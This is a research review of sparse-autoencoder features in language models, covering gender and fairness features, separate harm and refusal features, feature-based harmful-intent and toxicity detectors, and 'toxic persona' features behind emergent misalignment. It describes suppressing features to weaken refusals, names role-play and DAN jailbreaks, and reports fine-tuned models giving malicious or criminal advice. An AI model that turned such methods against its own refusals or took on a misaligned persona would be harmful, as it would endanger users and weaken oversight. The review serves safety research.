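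In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) applied a faster version of this method to Gemma 2 2B and 9B with Gemma Scope. They averaged each feature's activation over a biography, trained a classifier on the averages, and set the features they judged to be about gender to zero. The gender columns below show how well gender can be predicted from the classifier, where 50% is chance. "Worst group" is the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

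| Classifier | 2B: job | 2B: gender | 2B: worst group | 9B: job | 9B: gender | 9B: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the biased set | 69.6% | 79.5% | 4.1% | 70.8% | 78.2% | 23.4% |
| Gender features zeroed | 77.5% | 50.7% | 50.5% | 81.5% | 50.3% | 69.8% |
| Zeroed, then retrained on the biased set | 95.1% | 52.8% | 92.9% | 96.9% | 50.5% | 91.5% |
| Concept bottleneck, without a dictionary | 90.1% | 50.2% | 86.8% | 94.7% | 50.0% | 91.5% |
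| Trained on balanced data | 95.1% | 50.2% | 91.7% | 95.7% | 50.0% | 90.5% |

Zeroing the features removed nearly all the reliance on gender, and retraining made the classifier about as accurate as one trained on balanced data. The concept bottleneck, a simpler method that sorts biographies by their similarity to a list of chosen concepts, was slightly less accurate but didn't need a dictionary. The dictionary also provided a list of features that a person could inspect.

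Yin and colleagues changed the inputs to a separate classifier and left Gemma unchanged, so their results don't show that Gemma became less biased. The task also needed only group features, such as ones for pronouns, and no feature for sexism or fairness.

### Steering with features labelled "fairness"

In *debiaSAE*, Sasse, Chen and colleagues (2024) steered two versions of PaliGemma 2 10B, a model that reads images and text, with 12 Gemma Scope features from Gemma 2 9B. They chose the features by their Neuronpedia labels: five about fairness, five about gender equality and two about gender roles. The model had to pick the caption with the right pronoun for a person at work in a photo. In a harder version of the test, the question misstated the person's gender.

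In the best case, accuracy rose from 54.6% to 70.9%, and the model's advantage on photos of men over photos of women shrank from 89 percentage points to 3. In another case, steering mostly replaced one bias with another. A 90-point advantage for men became a 53-point advantage for women, while accuracy rose only from 50.1% to 55.3%. Prompting the model to choose fairly had no effect on accuracy.

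Feature 7624 in layer 13, labelled "terms related to gender dynamics and equity", gave the best result in seven of the eight comparisons, and a feature for gendered professions did so in the other. None of the five fairness features was best in any of them. The best setting for feature 7624 was sometimes +40 and sometimes −40. The feature may simply affect which pronoun the model prefers, since a feature that represented a commitment to equal treatment should not make the model fairer when pushed in either direction. Sasse and colleagues also chose the best feature, steering method and strength on the same photos they used to report the results, which makes the improvements look larger than they would on new photos.

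Judging by their labels, the fairness features seem to respond to words and topics more than to judgements. Three of the five are in the first two of Gemma 2 9B's 42 layers, where the model has done little to combine the words of a sentence. The label for one of these three describes instances of the word "fair". Feature 7379, from the Neuronpedia search, also seems to track the topic, since it promotes both "unfair" and "fairness".

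No published test shows that any public feature represents unfairness as a judgement. Such a feature would have to be active on Tom's half marks but not on the committee's discrimination policy, and none of these studies made that comparison. They also did not test features for religious groups, and no known study uses Llama Scope to examine race or gender. Feature 12148 in Gemma 2 2B is still the most promising from the Neuronpedia search. Its label and logits are consistent with a judgement that wrongdoers have escaped punishment, but also with a feature for news about corruption.

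## Harm and refusal as separate features in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1

When a chat model refuses to write a scam email, it may have separate representations of the harm the email would do and of its upcoming refusal, or it may have a single representation for both. Templeton and colleagues found a feature in Claude that was active on passages about fraud, drugs and abuse and also promoted the word "cannot", but they traced that effect on only one prompt.

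In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) looked for separate features for harm and refusal in the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They used Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, assuming that sparse autoencoders trained on the base models would also work on the chat models.

### The refusal direction

Their search started from a vector, $r$, that Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) described in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. Researchers compute $r$ by subtracting a chat model's average activations on harmless instructions from its average activations on harmful ones, much as Yu and colleagues computed their moral directions.

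When Arditi and colleagues added this direction to a model's activations, the model began to refuse harmless instructions, hence the name "refusal direction". But a chat model normally refuses the harmful instructions and answers the harmless ones, so the subtraction cannot separate harm from refusal, and $r$ could represent either or a mixture of the two.

*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that refusal in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 depends on families of directions that span up to five dimensions, so treating refusal as a single direction is a simplification. A search for features that starts from only one direction may miss relevant ones.

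### Choosing twenty features

Yeo and colleagues took $r$ from layer 15 of Gemma and layer 11 of Llama. At every layer, they kept the ten features whose decoder directions had the highest cosine similarity with $r$. This left at most 260 candidates in Gemma, which has 26 layers, and 320 in Llama, which has 32.

Similarity to $r$ doesn't show that a feature affects the output, so the researchers also estimated each candidate's causal effect. Suppose that a model is about to answer a harmful request with "I", as in "I cannot help with that". An experimenter could give one feature the value it has in a comparison run that leads to a different first word, and see how the probabilities change. Repeating this for every feature would be slow. Attribution patching instead estimates all the effects together, from how steeply the output changes with each feature:

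$$E_i \approx g_i\,(f_i' - f_i)$$

$f_i$ is the feature's activation on the request, and $f_i'$ is its activation in the comparison run. The slope $g_i$ is how much the probability of the other word minus the probability of "I" changes per unit increase in the feature's activation. As a made-up example, a feature with an activation of 5 on the request, 0 in the comparison run and a slope of −0.04 has an estimated effect of −0.04 × (0 − 5) = 0.2. The researchers averaged these estimates over the tokens of each request and kept the 20 features with the largest effects.

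Attribution patching measures a feature's effect only on the first word of the reply. When Yeo and colleagues used it on Gemma without the similarity filter, it often picked features for creativity or programming syntax. The filter removed these, but it also made the result depend more on the refusal direction $r$, which the researchers had already used to compute the comparison values. Their 20 features are therefore the most influential of those near $r$, and other harm features could lie elsewhere in the dictionary.

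### Sorting the features into harm and refusal

The researchers repeated the selection for seven categories of harmful question from the CatQA collection: illegal activity, child abuse, hate and violence, physical harm, economic harm, fraud, and adult content. They left out CatQA's other four categories because the models did not refuse those questions reliably enough.

Each category had its own list of 20 features. In Gemma, seven features were on all seven lists, leaving 13 others per category. In Llama, ten were on every list, leaving ten others per category. Yeo and colleagues call the remaining features "specific", although some appeared on several lists. Those that did often concerned violence, legal terms or consequences.

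Yeo and colleagues altered either the shared or the specific features while holding the other group fixed, and measured how often the model still refused. Altering the shared features had a larger effect, even compared with altering the specific features for the category being tested. In Llama, altering the specific features alone had very little effect. They concluded that the shared features represent refusal and the specific ones harmful concepts such as violence or drugs.

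They avoided sorting the features by automatic labels, which they considered unreliable, and the labels they published are inconclusive. Of four Llama examples, three concern product regulations or safe use, and one concerns violence and the consequences of conflict. The caption presents all four as refusal features, but the appendix describes them as coming from both groups. The groups also have similar average cosines with the refusal direction, 0.23 for the shared features and 0.19 for the specific ones.

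### What happened when harm features were suppressed

If recognising harm leads to refusal, suppressing the harm features should weaken the refusal features. Yeo and colleagues multiplied the harm features' activations by −3, which reverses their sign and triples their size. They then measured the refusal features on the markers at the end of the prompt, where those features are most active. The suppression rate is the share of activity lost:

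$$S = \frac{A_{\text{before}} - A_{\text{after}}}{A_{\text{before}}}$$

A fall from 10 to 5.2, for example, gives a rate of 0.48. The researchers also measured how far the probability of "I" as the first word fell. The table gives averages over the seven categories.

| Model | Features altered | Suppression of refusal features | Drop in probability of "I" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Harm | 0.48 | 0.71 |
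| Gemma 2 2B | Random | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Harm | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Random | 0.19 | 0.04 |

The suppression rates describe activity inside the model. A rate of 0.48 does not mean that Gemma refused 48% fewer requests.

The harm features had almost ten times the effect of random ones on the refusal features in Gemma, but less than three times the effect in Llama. Yeo and colleagues don't explain the difference, but the strength of the intervention may be part of the reason. They used −3 for both models here, but in an earlier test of several strengths they had chosen −3 for Gemma and −1 for Llama, which they found more sensitive.

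Yeo and colleagues report in a later check that Gemma still scored 73% on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, at a strength of −3. Llama's score on the same questions fell from 81.7% to 77.6% even with the settings chosen for it. Tripling the strength could disturb Llama so much that its refusal features become less active whichever features the experimenter alters. The probability of "I" differs more clearly in Llama, at 0.37 against 0.04, so the case for Llama is stronger than the suppression rates alone suggest.

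The random control is also weaker than its size suggests. The random set was 100 times as large as the harm set, or about 1,000 features in Llama, but only about 50 of Llama Scope's 32,768 features are active on an average token. Typically, only one or two of the random features would therefore be active at a time, and multiplying an inactive feature by −3 leaves it at zero. The harm features, however, were chosen because they mattered on these same requests. A stricter control would use features that are just as active on the requests but unrelated to harm, such as features for questions or step-by-step instructions.

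Even with these reservations, the Gemma result is good evidence that some features tied to particular kinds of harmful request feed into features that all the categories share. It is less clear that "harm" and "refusal" are accurate names for the two groups.

### Topic, request or judgement

A feature that activates on harmful requests could represent the topic, a request for help with something wrong, or a judgement that the act would hurt someone. The invented texts below separate these possibilities from refusal.

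| What the feature represents | Text that should activate it | Where the sorting would probably put it |
|---|---|---|
| The topic of fraud | The bank published a guide to spotting fraud | Harm |
| A request for help with a wrong | Help me trick my grandmother out of her savings | Refusal |
| A judgement that an act is harmful | He tricked his grandmother out of her savings | Refusal |
| A coming refusal | What did I have for breakfast today? | Refusal |

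A feature for a general judgement of harm would apply to all seven categories, so it would be on every list and count as a refusal feature. A feature for the topic of fraud would be on one or two lists and count as a harm feature. Yeo and colleagues describe harm leading to refusal, but their results could instead show topics leading to a judgement of harm. Their design can't distinguish these two explanations because the sorting step used only harmful requests that the models usually refused, with no harmless questions on the same topics or stories about wrongdoing.

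Other work also suggests that a prompt's topic strongly influences refusal. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* (Lee, Breck and Arditi, 2025) traced which early features contribute to the refusal direction. For a prompt about hugging, the most influential was a "sexual content" feature. Hugging is not usually sexual, so the feature was probably responding to an association rather than to any harm.

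*Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) describes a simple classifier that sorts harmful prompts into ten categories from a model's activations. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.903 on the first layer's output and 0.937 on the best layer's. A single layer can do little more than combine nearby words and their meanings, so wording seems to reveal most of what distinguishes the categories, and features that differ between them need not involve any judgement.

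*REINS* (2026), a method for making models refuse more reliably, separates harm features from refusal features, as Yeo and colleagues do. But its harm features are the ones that support writing the harmful answer, so suppressing them makes that answer less likely, whereas suppressing Yeo and colleagues' harm features makes a refusal less likely. The two sets of harm features must therefore be largely different.

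### Support from directions without a dictionary

The best evidence that harm and refusal are separate comes from *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which used averaged directions instead of dictionary features. The study covered chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2, and included harmless instructions that a model refused and harmful ones that it answered. These mistakes make it possible to distinguish harm from refusal, which the subtraction that produces $r$ cannot do.

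The models' activations at the last token of the user's instruction clustered by whether the instruction was harmful, while those at the last token before the reply clustered by whether the model would refuse. Zhao and colleagues also checked neighbouring positions, and only the last token of the instruction correctly separated harmful from harmless instructions in all the models. Yeo and colleagues measured their refusal features on the closing markers, which is consistent with these results.

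Zhao and colleagues then added a question to harmless instructions, asking whether the prompt could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". Steering along the harm direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". A push towards refusing is unlikely to produce "Certainly", so this is strong evidence that the direction carries information about harm. Steering along the refusal direction mostly left the answer at "No". This result is less informative, because "No" is also a natural way to begin a refusal.

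This test comes closer to measuring a judgement of harm than anything in Yeo and colleagues' study, because the model has to answer a question about consequences. The result could still reflect topic, since a model steered towards the topic of weapons might also answer "Certainly". Zhao and colleagues found that harm directions differed more between kinds of risk than refusal directions did. Yeo and colleagues' sorting shows the same pattern, and differences in topic could explain it in both studies.

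*Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) describes a similar split for questions unrelated to harm. Models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters had a signal for maths and coding questions with no valid answer, but it was poorly aligned with their refusal direction, and they often answered anyway. The base models had the same weak alignment before any training to refuse. This makes it more plausible that models represent a reason for declining separately from the decision to decline.

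### Later work on the same models

*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured the harm and refusal directions in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, the model that Yeo and colleagues used. The two directions were most similar around layer 12 and became less similar in later layers, especially from layer 20 to layer 28. This supports the view that harm and refusal are separate, but it weakens Yeo and colleagues' method for separating them. They took Llama's refusal direction from layer 11, close to where the two directions are most similar, so features near that direction could easily represent harm.

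Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) interpret the category-specific features differently in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*. They studied refusal in the chat versions of Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B with chat-trained dictionaries, looking only at the token just before the reply. They too found a core of features shared across types of refusal, along with more specialised ones. But they think the specialised features affect how a model refuses, for example by citing a policy or asking for missing details. Some of Yeo and colleagues' "harm" features could likewise lead to a particular style of refusal. This is less likely for features that respond to words in the request, such as a "risky behaviour" feature that was active on "overdosing".

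*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) does not settle whether harm and refusal are separate features. It introduced dictionaries, trained on educational web pages, for the chat versions of three Qwen3 models. To find refusal features, the researchers looked for ones active while a model read a sample refusal of a hacking request. They then steered with one feature per model. In Qwen3 4B, steering raised refusals of unsafe prompts in the XSTest benchmark from 68.5% to 95%, and refusals of safe prompts from 3.2% to 51.6%. Zhao and colleagues had found that pushing a model along either the harm direction or the refusal direction makes it refuse harmless requests, so the increase does not show which of the two the Qwen feature represents.

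Joad and colleagues' prompts would allow a better test, because they include requests that a model should decline for reasons other than harm, such as incomplete questions and tasks beyond its abilities. Researchers could run these prompts through Gemma and Llama and check which of Yeo and colleagues' "refusal features" are active. A feature that is active when the model declines a harmless request, such as guessing what a user had for breakfast, would probably represent refusal. Better candidates for a general representation of harm would be features that are active only on harmful requests, including those the model answers.

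## Recognising harmful text with dictionary features

If a feature is active only on harmful requests, developers could use it to spot such requests before a chat model answers them. A simpler method can already do this without a dictionary. A linear probe is a small classifier that computes the probability that a text is harmful directly from the model's activation vector $x$:

$$p(\text{harmful}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + w_0)}}$$

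The weights $w$ form a direction, much like a feature's encoder weights, and $w_0$ is an offset. The probe learns both from texts that people have labelled as harmful or harmless. A sparse autoencoder learns thousands of directions without such labels, and the best direction for detecting harm may not be among them.

### Google DeepMind's test of harmful intent

A probe may also learn accidental patterns in its training texts, such as a difference in punctuation, and then fail on texts that lack them. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from the Google DeepMind team behind Gemma Scope, expected a detector built from a few features to avoid this problem. In March 2025 they published a test of this on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, using layer 20 activations.

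The detectors had to recognise prompts that sought help with something harmful, whether or not Gemma would refuse. The training set combined harmful requests from HarmBench, a safety benchmark, with ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. The researchers wrapped some harmful requests in jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, for instance by asking it to play a role. They also made some harmful-looking prompts harmless, for example by asking only how many words the text contained, so a detector that relied on alarming words would get them wrong.

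The training set had 4,046 prompts, and the familiar test had another 1,014 of the same kind. The unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution, test had 3,850 prompts from other collections, including two new jailbreaks and two new harmless tasks, such as repeating the text in capital letters. The scores below are AUROC values, the probability that a detector ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5.

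| Detector | Familiar prompts | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the activations | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| One feature | Much worse, even on the training prompts | Worse, though the best one sometimes came close |
| About 20 features | Nearly perfect | Clearly worse than the linear probe |
| Linear probe on the dictionary's reconstruction | About 0.002 lower than on the activations | About 0.05 lower than on the activations |

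The features therefore did worst where the researchers had expected them to have an advantage. Training the dictionaries further on chats closed only about half of the gap.

One reason, shown in the last row of the table, is that the dictionary had left out some of the relevant information. A probe on the reconstruction can use all the active features at once, but it still lost accuracy on unfamiliar prompts. Smith and colleagues also suggested that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or that the dictionaries had not learned the right concepts cleanly. They thought several of these explanations were probably true.

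The dictionary helped the researchers find a flaw in their data. One of the features that best separated the two training collections seemed to respond to question marks. It could separate them because only the harmless collection contained questions. The researchers removed this and other formatting differences before the final comparison. The linear probe also benefited from this cleaning, even though the dictionary had helped find the flaw, so the comparison is slightly unfair to the features. Some accidental differences between the collections may have remained, which would make the task easier than monitoring real conversations.

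The team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, citing this test and negative results from other groups. They still considered the method useful for exploring data and unexplained behaviour, and Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 nine months later. They also concluded that linear probes could monitor for unsafe behaviour using little compute.

### Was it a fair test of dictionaries?

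An earlier, broader comparison had similar results. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) used Gemma Scope and Llama Scope on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines. For each task, they picked the classifier that did best on a validation set, first from standard methods alone and then from standard methods plus feature-based probes. With enough balanced training data, the feature-based probes did best on 14 tasks, but adding them slightly lowered the average test score.

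The researchers then made the tasks harder by using few training examples, unbalanced classes or wrong labels. The features did not improve average performance in any of these conditions. They also often did worse than a linear probe on eight tasks in which the test texts differed from the training texts, for example in language.

Anthropic's researchers found that features had a small advantage in detecting biology-related misuse. Their classifier used each feature's highest activation anywhere in the prompt, which helps when the evidence is spread over many words. Smith and colleagues found that using the highest activations made little difference in their own test, possibly because Gemma gathers the relevant information at the end of the user's turn. Kantamneni and colleagues found that probes that could weigh all the tokens could match this kind of advantage without a dictionary.

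Marks, who worked on *Sparse Feature Circuits*, thought the harmful-intent test was weak evidence about the quality of dictionaries. He argued that even a perfect dictionary might not beat a linear probe, because a classifier that uses only a few good concepts need not generalise better. He thought a fairer test would let people remove irrelevant features by hand, as he and his colleagues had done with gender features in biographies. A member of the DeepMind team replied that people want to detect harmful intent, and that such a large gap suggested the dictionaries had not found the right concepts.

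Kantamneni and colleagues had tried a small version of what Marks proposed. They asked OpenAI's o1 model to rank eight features by how relevant their labels were to a task, and dropped the less relevant ones. This raised scores on unfamiliar text by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, but a third task seemed to need all eight features. None of the three tasks concerned harm. Marks also acknowledged that deleting gendered words works well on the biographies, which makes his group's earlier success less impressive.

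### Toxic text in 13 languages

*Qwen-Scope* reports more favourable results, though on a different task. Its classifier detects toxic text, such as abusive comments, using features from two base models, Qwen3 1.7B and 8B. For each of 13 languages, the Qwen team used 2,000 toxic and 2,000 clean texts to choose features, and another 500 of each for testing.

They counted a feature as firing on a text if it was active on at least one token. They then ranked the features at each layer by the difference between two rates:

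$$\Delta_i = P(\text{feature } i \text{ fires} \mid \text{toxic}) - P(\text{feature } i \text{ fires} \mid \text{clean})$$

For example, a feature that fired on 1,700 of the toxic texts and 100 of the clean ones would score 0.85 − 0.05 = 0.80. The team kept at most ten of the highest-scoring features. The classifier labels a new text toxic if any of these features fires on any token. It has no weights to train, and a person can trace every decision to a feature and a token.

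The best layer gave an F1 score above 0.90 on English in both models. F1 combines the share of toxic texts that a classifier catches with the share of the texts it flags that are toxic. A classifier that caught 450 of the 500 toxic texts and wrongly flagged 50 clean ones would score 0.90. One that flagged every text would still score 0.67.

The rule may work less well on long texts, because a single stray activation is enough to trigger it. The ethics feature 3614 in Gemma has a density of 0.281%. If a feature fired on that share of tokens in clean text, and its activations were independent, it would fire at least once in about 5% of 20-token texts and 25% of 100-token texts. Activations on neighbouring tokens are rarely independent, so the real increase could be smaller. Requiring a stronger activation would reduce these false alarms but also miss faint signs of abuse.

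The team tested whether the features respond to more than English words by applying those chosen on English texts to the other languages. These features worked well in several European languages, including Russian and French, less well in Chinese and Arabic, and worst in Amharic. The larger model generally did better than the smaller one. When the team chose features separately for each language, the European languages shared more features than distant languages did, especially in the middle layers.

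Features that respond only to English insults would hardly work in Russian, which uses a different alphabet, so some of these features must respond to something more general. The poor results in Amharic are harder to interpret, because the features could be too closely tied to English and related languages, or the models could understand Amharic badly.

*Qwen-Scope* does not compare its classifier with a linear probe. It emphasises that a tenth of the labelled texts was enough to keep about 99% of the performance, but a linear probe may also need few examples. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) compares toxicity classifiers trained on features from Gemma 2 9B with classifiers trained on the model's raw activations, in several languages.

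| Gemma 2 9B model | Layer | Features | Raw activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 9 | 0.759 | 0.772 |
| Base | 20 | 0.794 | 0.792 |
| Base | 31 | 0.766 | 0.765 |
| Chat | 9 | 0.754 | 0.755 |
| Chat | 20 | 0.784 | 0.770 |
| Chat | 31 | 0.751 | 0.755 |

Features and raw activations did about equally well at detecting toxic text, whereas the linear probe was clearly better at detecting harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts. This may be because toxic text often contains telltale words that a few features can represent, while harmful intent depends on what the user wants done with the words. For example, a prompt may include a dangerous request only to have its words counted. Kantamneni and colleagues' feature-based probes similarly did better on simple tasks for which the dictionary had one highly relevant feature.

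Features can also help build a detector without being part of it. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Less is Enough*, used a dictionary to find relevant features that a training set didn't activate, then had a language model write examples that activated them. Training on these examples improved toxicity detection.

### The named features of Safe-SAIL

Qwen-Scope's classifier can use a feature without anyone knowing what it represents. In *Safe-SAIL*, Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) instead set out to describe features in detail. They trained dictionaries for the chat version of Qwen2.5 3B and published explanations of 1,758 features from five layers spread through the model. The features fall into four categories: pornography (309 features), politics, violence and terror.

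Explaining every feature in many dictionaries would be expensive, so the researchers needed a way to choose a dictionary first. They built 10,000 pairs of texts, in which a language model had rewritten the original to remove one concept and keep the rest. In one pair, "terrorist organizations" became "enemy forces". For each feature, they computed how often it fired on the original but not on the rewrite:

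$$q_i = \frac{\text{pairs in which feature } i \text{ fires only on the original}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Weng and colleagues then counted the features with $q_i$ above 0.25. They chose this threshold by experiment, but it also has a mathematical justification. A feature that fired at random on a share $p$ of all texts would have an expected $q_i$ of $p(1-p)$, which is at most 0.25. Features above the threshold are therefore likely to have some connection to the concept.

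The table compares dictionaries trained on the output of the layer 17 MLP, the part of the layer that contains its neurons. Each dictionary has 20,480 features.

| Active features per token | Reconstruction error | Features with $q_i$ above 0.25 | Safety features found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.0346 | 130 | 366 |
| 200 | 0.0191 | 406 | 1,160 |
| 500 | 0.0125 | 215 | 775 |
| 1,000 | 0.0061 | 25 | 264 |
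| 2,000 | 0.0004 | 3 | 0 |

The most accurate dictionary had no usable safety features. Beyond a certain point, less sparse dictionaries were less useful for finding harm features, though they may keep more weak activations. A residual-stream dictionary with 200 active features yielded 505 safety features, fewer than half as many as the MLP dictionary with the same sparsity. The quick count predicted the eventual number of safety features fairly well, partly because the researchers also used pairs of this kind to decide which features were related to safety.

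A language model tested each explanation by using it to predict where the feature would fire. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the best explanations of the three models compared, with an average correlation of 0.33 between predicted and actual activations. That accounts for only about a tenth of the variation, so many of the explanations are rough guides at best.

Most of the features would also make poor detectors by themselves. To count as a safety feature, a feature had to fire on at least 20% of the texts with a concept, and at least 75% of the texts it fired on had to contain that concept. A feature that barely met both conditions would miss four out of five relevant texts and fire on about 7% of the rewrites. If 1% of incoming texts contained the concept and the feature fired on 7% of the others, about 3% of its alarms would be correct. Its false alarm rate on ordinary text would probably be lower,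 since the rewrites were deliberately similar to the originals. A detector could combine many such features, but Weng and colleagues did not compare such a detector with a linear probe.

Three features were compared with Qwen's answers about 20 pornographic websites. The features were usually active when Qwen recognised a site as pornographic, though two of them mostly responded to patterns in web addresses. All three were almost inactive on OnlyFans, which Qwen confidently identified as an adult site, so a detector based on them would have missed it.

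In another example, the researchers gave Qwen the same request involving child trafficking in English and in Hindi. It refused in English and complied in Hindi, where one trafficking feature fell from 0.62 to zero and another from 0.47 to 0.18. Qwen-Scope's toxicity features also transfer unevenly between languages, and this example suggests that a detector could fail in the same languages as the model's own safeguards. However, it is only one request, and Weng and colleagues say they have only preliminary evidence that the features cause the model's behaviour.

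A text can also belong to one of the four categories without showing harmful intent. One text in the terror category describes a shooting game, and one in the politics category is a coding question from a persecuted member of a religious group that the dataset labels a cult. Neither text asks for help in hurting anyone, though features that respond to them may be useful for filtering topics.

### Putting the results on the same footing

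Dictionaries may have a clearer advantage when developers have no examples of the harm they want to detect. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, grouped safe texts by their features and flagged new texts that were far from the nearest group. Across six chat models, the better of their two methods scored AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.94, compared with 0.97 to 0.99 for a linear probe trained with unsafe examples. A standard statistical distance not restricted to a small set of features came within 0.04 of the better method on five of the six models, so much of the performance may not depend on sparse features.

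| Source | What the detector looks for | Models | Result with features | Result with a linear classifier on activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues | Harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts | Gemma 2 9B chat | Below the linear probe | AUROC 0.999 |
| *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* | Toxicity in several languages | Gemma 2 9B base, layer 20 | F1 0.794 | F1 0.792 |
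| *Qwen-Scope* | Toxicity in English | Qwen3 1.7B and 8B base | F1 above 0.90 | Not tested |
| Chen and colleagues | Unsafe text, without unsafe training examples | Six chat models | AUROC 0.79 to 0.94 | AUROC 0.97 to 0.99, with unsafe training examples |

The scores in different rows aren't directly comparable. AUROC measures how well a detector orders texts, while F1 depends on the threshold it uses to separate toxic text from clean text. The dictionaries also differ in their training text. Qwen-Scope used general pretraining data, while Safe-SAIL used questions and answers about its four categories, which probably produced more harm features.

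A fair comparison of the two methods would use the same model, labelled texts and measure. Researchers could train a linear probe on Qwen-Scope's 4,000 English texts and test whether it carries over to Amharic better than the features do. They could also try Qwen-Scope's rule on DeepMind's harder prompts. The rule would probably flag a dangerous request inside a word-counting exercise, because the feature only has to fire once.

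No known study has repeated either DeepMind's test or Qwen-Scope's. Outsiders could not reproduce DeepMind's test exactly, because some of the unfamiliar data it used came from an internal collection of chats. The closest later evidence comes from Chen and colleagues. The linear probe again did better in their results, although it had the advantage of training on unsafe examples.

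## Villain, cruelty and manipulation features in retrained models

When further training changes a model unexpectedly, a sparse autoencoder can help developers find out what changed inside it. OpenAI used one to explain a surprising change in GPT-4o, and other researchers have since found similar features in open models. This is the clearest case of outsiders checking a closed lab's finding about features for bad behaviour.

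### Emergent misalignment in GPT-4o

Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that appears after developers train a model further on narrowly bad data. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it when they trained GPT-4o to write insecure code and the model began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. In OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), GPT-4o trained on wrong advice about car maintenance answered a request for quick ways to make money with a list of crimes.

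In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) investigated the cause. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, such as health, law and personal finance, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. GPT-4o became misaligned after training on either kind of wrong answer, but not after training on correct ones. The subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect. The researchers counted a reply as misaligned if it showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

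They then trained a dictionary of 2.1 million features on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model. They ran the original and retrained chat models on 44 test questions and ranked the features by how much their average activation rose after retraining. They steered with each of the top 1,000 features, then tuned the steering strength for the 40 most promising, allowing at most 10% incoherent replies. They kept the ten features that controlled misalignment most strongly.

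Wang and colleagues called the most effective feature, #10, the "toxic persona" feature. Its number reflects its rank, as it had the tenth-largest rise. In ordinary documents, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, such as a wartime pilot joking about his attacks on civilians. In chats, it responds most to jailbreaks that tell the model to play a character without limits. It distinguished these jailbreaks from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.96 and from other kinds of jailbreak with an AUROC of 0.93.

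Turning up the toxic persona feature in the original GPT-4o produced replies in the style of a comically evil character. Turning it down almost eliminated misalignment in models retrained on insecure code, but reduced it less in models retrained on bad legal advice. Most of the other nine features concern sarcasm or satire, and their effects differ. For instance, the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts without making it less accurate, while a satire feature made it give more false answers.

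The researchers also found that turning this feature up made the original GPT-4o better at predicting the wrong answers in all the bad-advice datasets, which would explain why training on bad advice strengthens it. GPT-4o had probably learned to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text. A character who gives harmful advice fits the new examples well, so training strengthens that character along with its other habits.

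### The search in Llama and Qwen

GPT-4o's weights are private, so outsiders could not examine feature #10 itself. In *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models*, Arditi and Chen (2025) describe a similar search in the chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They did the work in Anthropic's fellowship programme in May 2025 and stopped when they learned of OpenAI's results.

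They trained each model further on bad medical advice. Then they ran the original and retrained versions on the same medical questions and averaged the residual stream at the last token before the reply. Much as Yu and colleagues did with moral directions, they subtracted one average from the other and, at each layer, kept the 200 of 131,072 features whose decoder directions had the highest cosine similarity to the difference. OpenAI instead compared the features' activations over the whole prompt.

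To find out which of the 200 features affect behaviour, Arditi and Chen wrote 32 questions, each with one good and one bad answer, such as whether to return a lost wallet or keep the cash. They steered with each feature and measured how much the probability of the bad answer changed. The features with the largest effects were concentrated around layers 7 to 11 in Llama and 11 to 15 in Qwen, so the researchers focused on layer 11 in Llama and layer 15 in Qwen.

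They then inspected the 200 features at that layer by hand, using the steering results, Claude's automatic labels and its ratings of each feature's relevance to misalignment. They picked ten per model that they found particularly interesting, so these are good examples rather than the top of a ranking. Arditi and Chen point out that the multiple-choice test is a rough guide, because a feature that merely favours the answer "A" could do well on it.

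The ten Llama features have cosines of 0.079 to 0.134 with this difference, somewhat higher than random directions would typically reach. If the ten directions were perpendicular, their share of its squared length would be

$$0.134^2 + 0.127^2 + \dots + 0.079^2 \approx 0.11$$

About nine-tenths of the change that bad advice caused at this position lies outside the ten features. Some of it presumably concerns medicine or the style of the replies.

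The selection depends little on chance differences between training runs. When Arditi and Chen repeated the training with three random seeds, 145 of the top 200 Llama features and 158 of the top 200 Qwen features appeared in all three runs. The 145 included all ten selected Llama features. Of the ten selected Qwen features, nine appeared in at least two runs and five in all three.

### An evil persona, a manipulator and a sadist

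Llama feature F87027 is active on versions of the well-known "Do Anything Now" (DAN) jailbreaks that ask the model to be evil. With the feature turned up, Llama asked for disasters that would kill millions when offered one free wish. When asked to choose historical figures for a dinner party, it picked mostly dictators, plus a serial killer.

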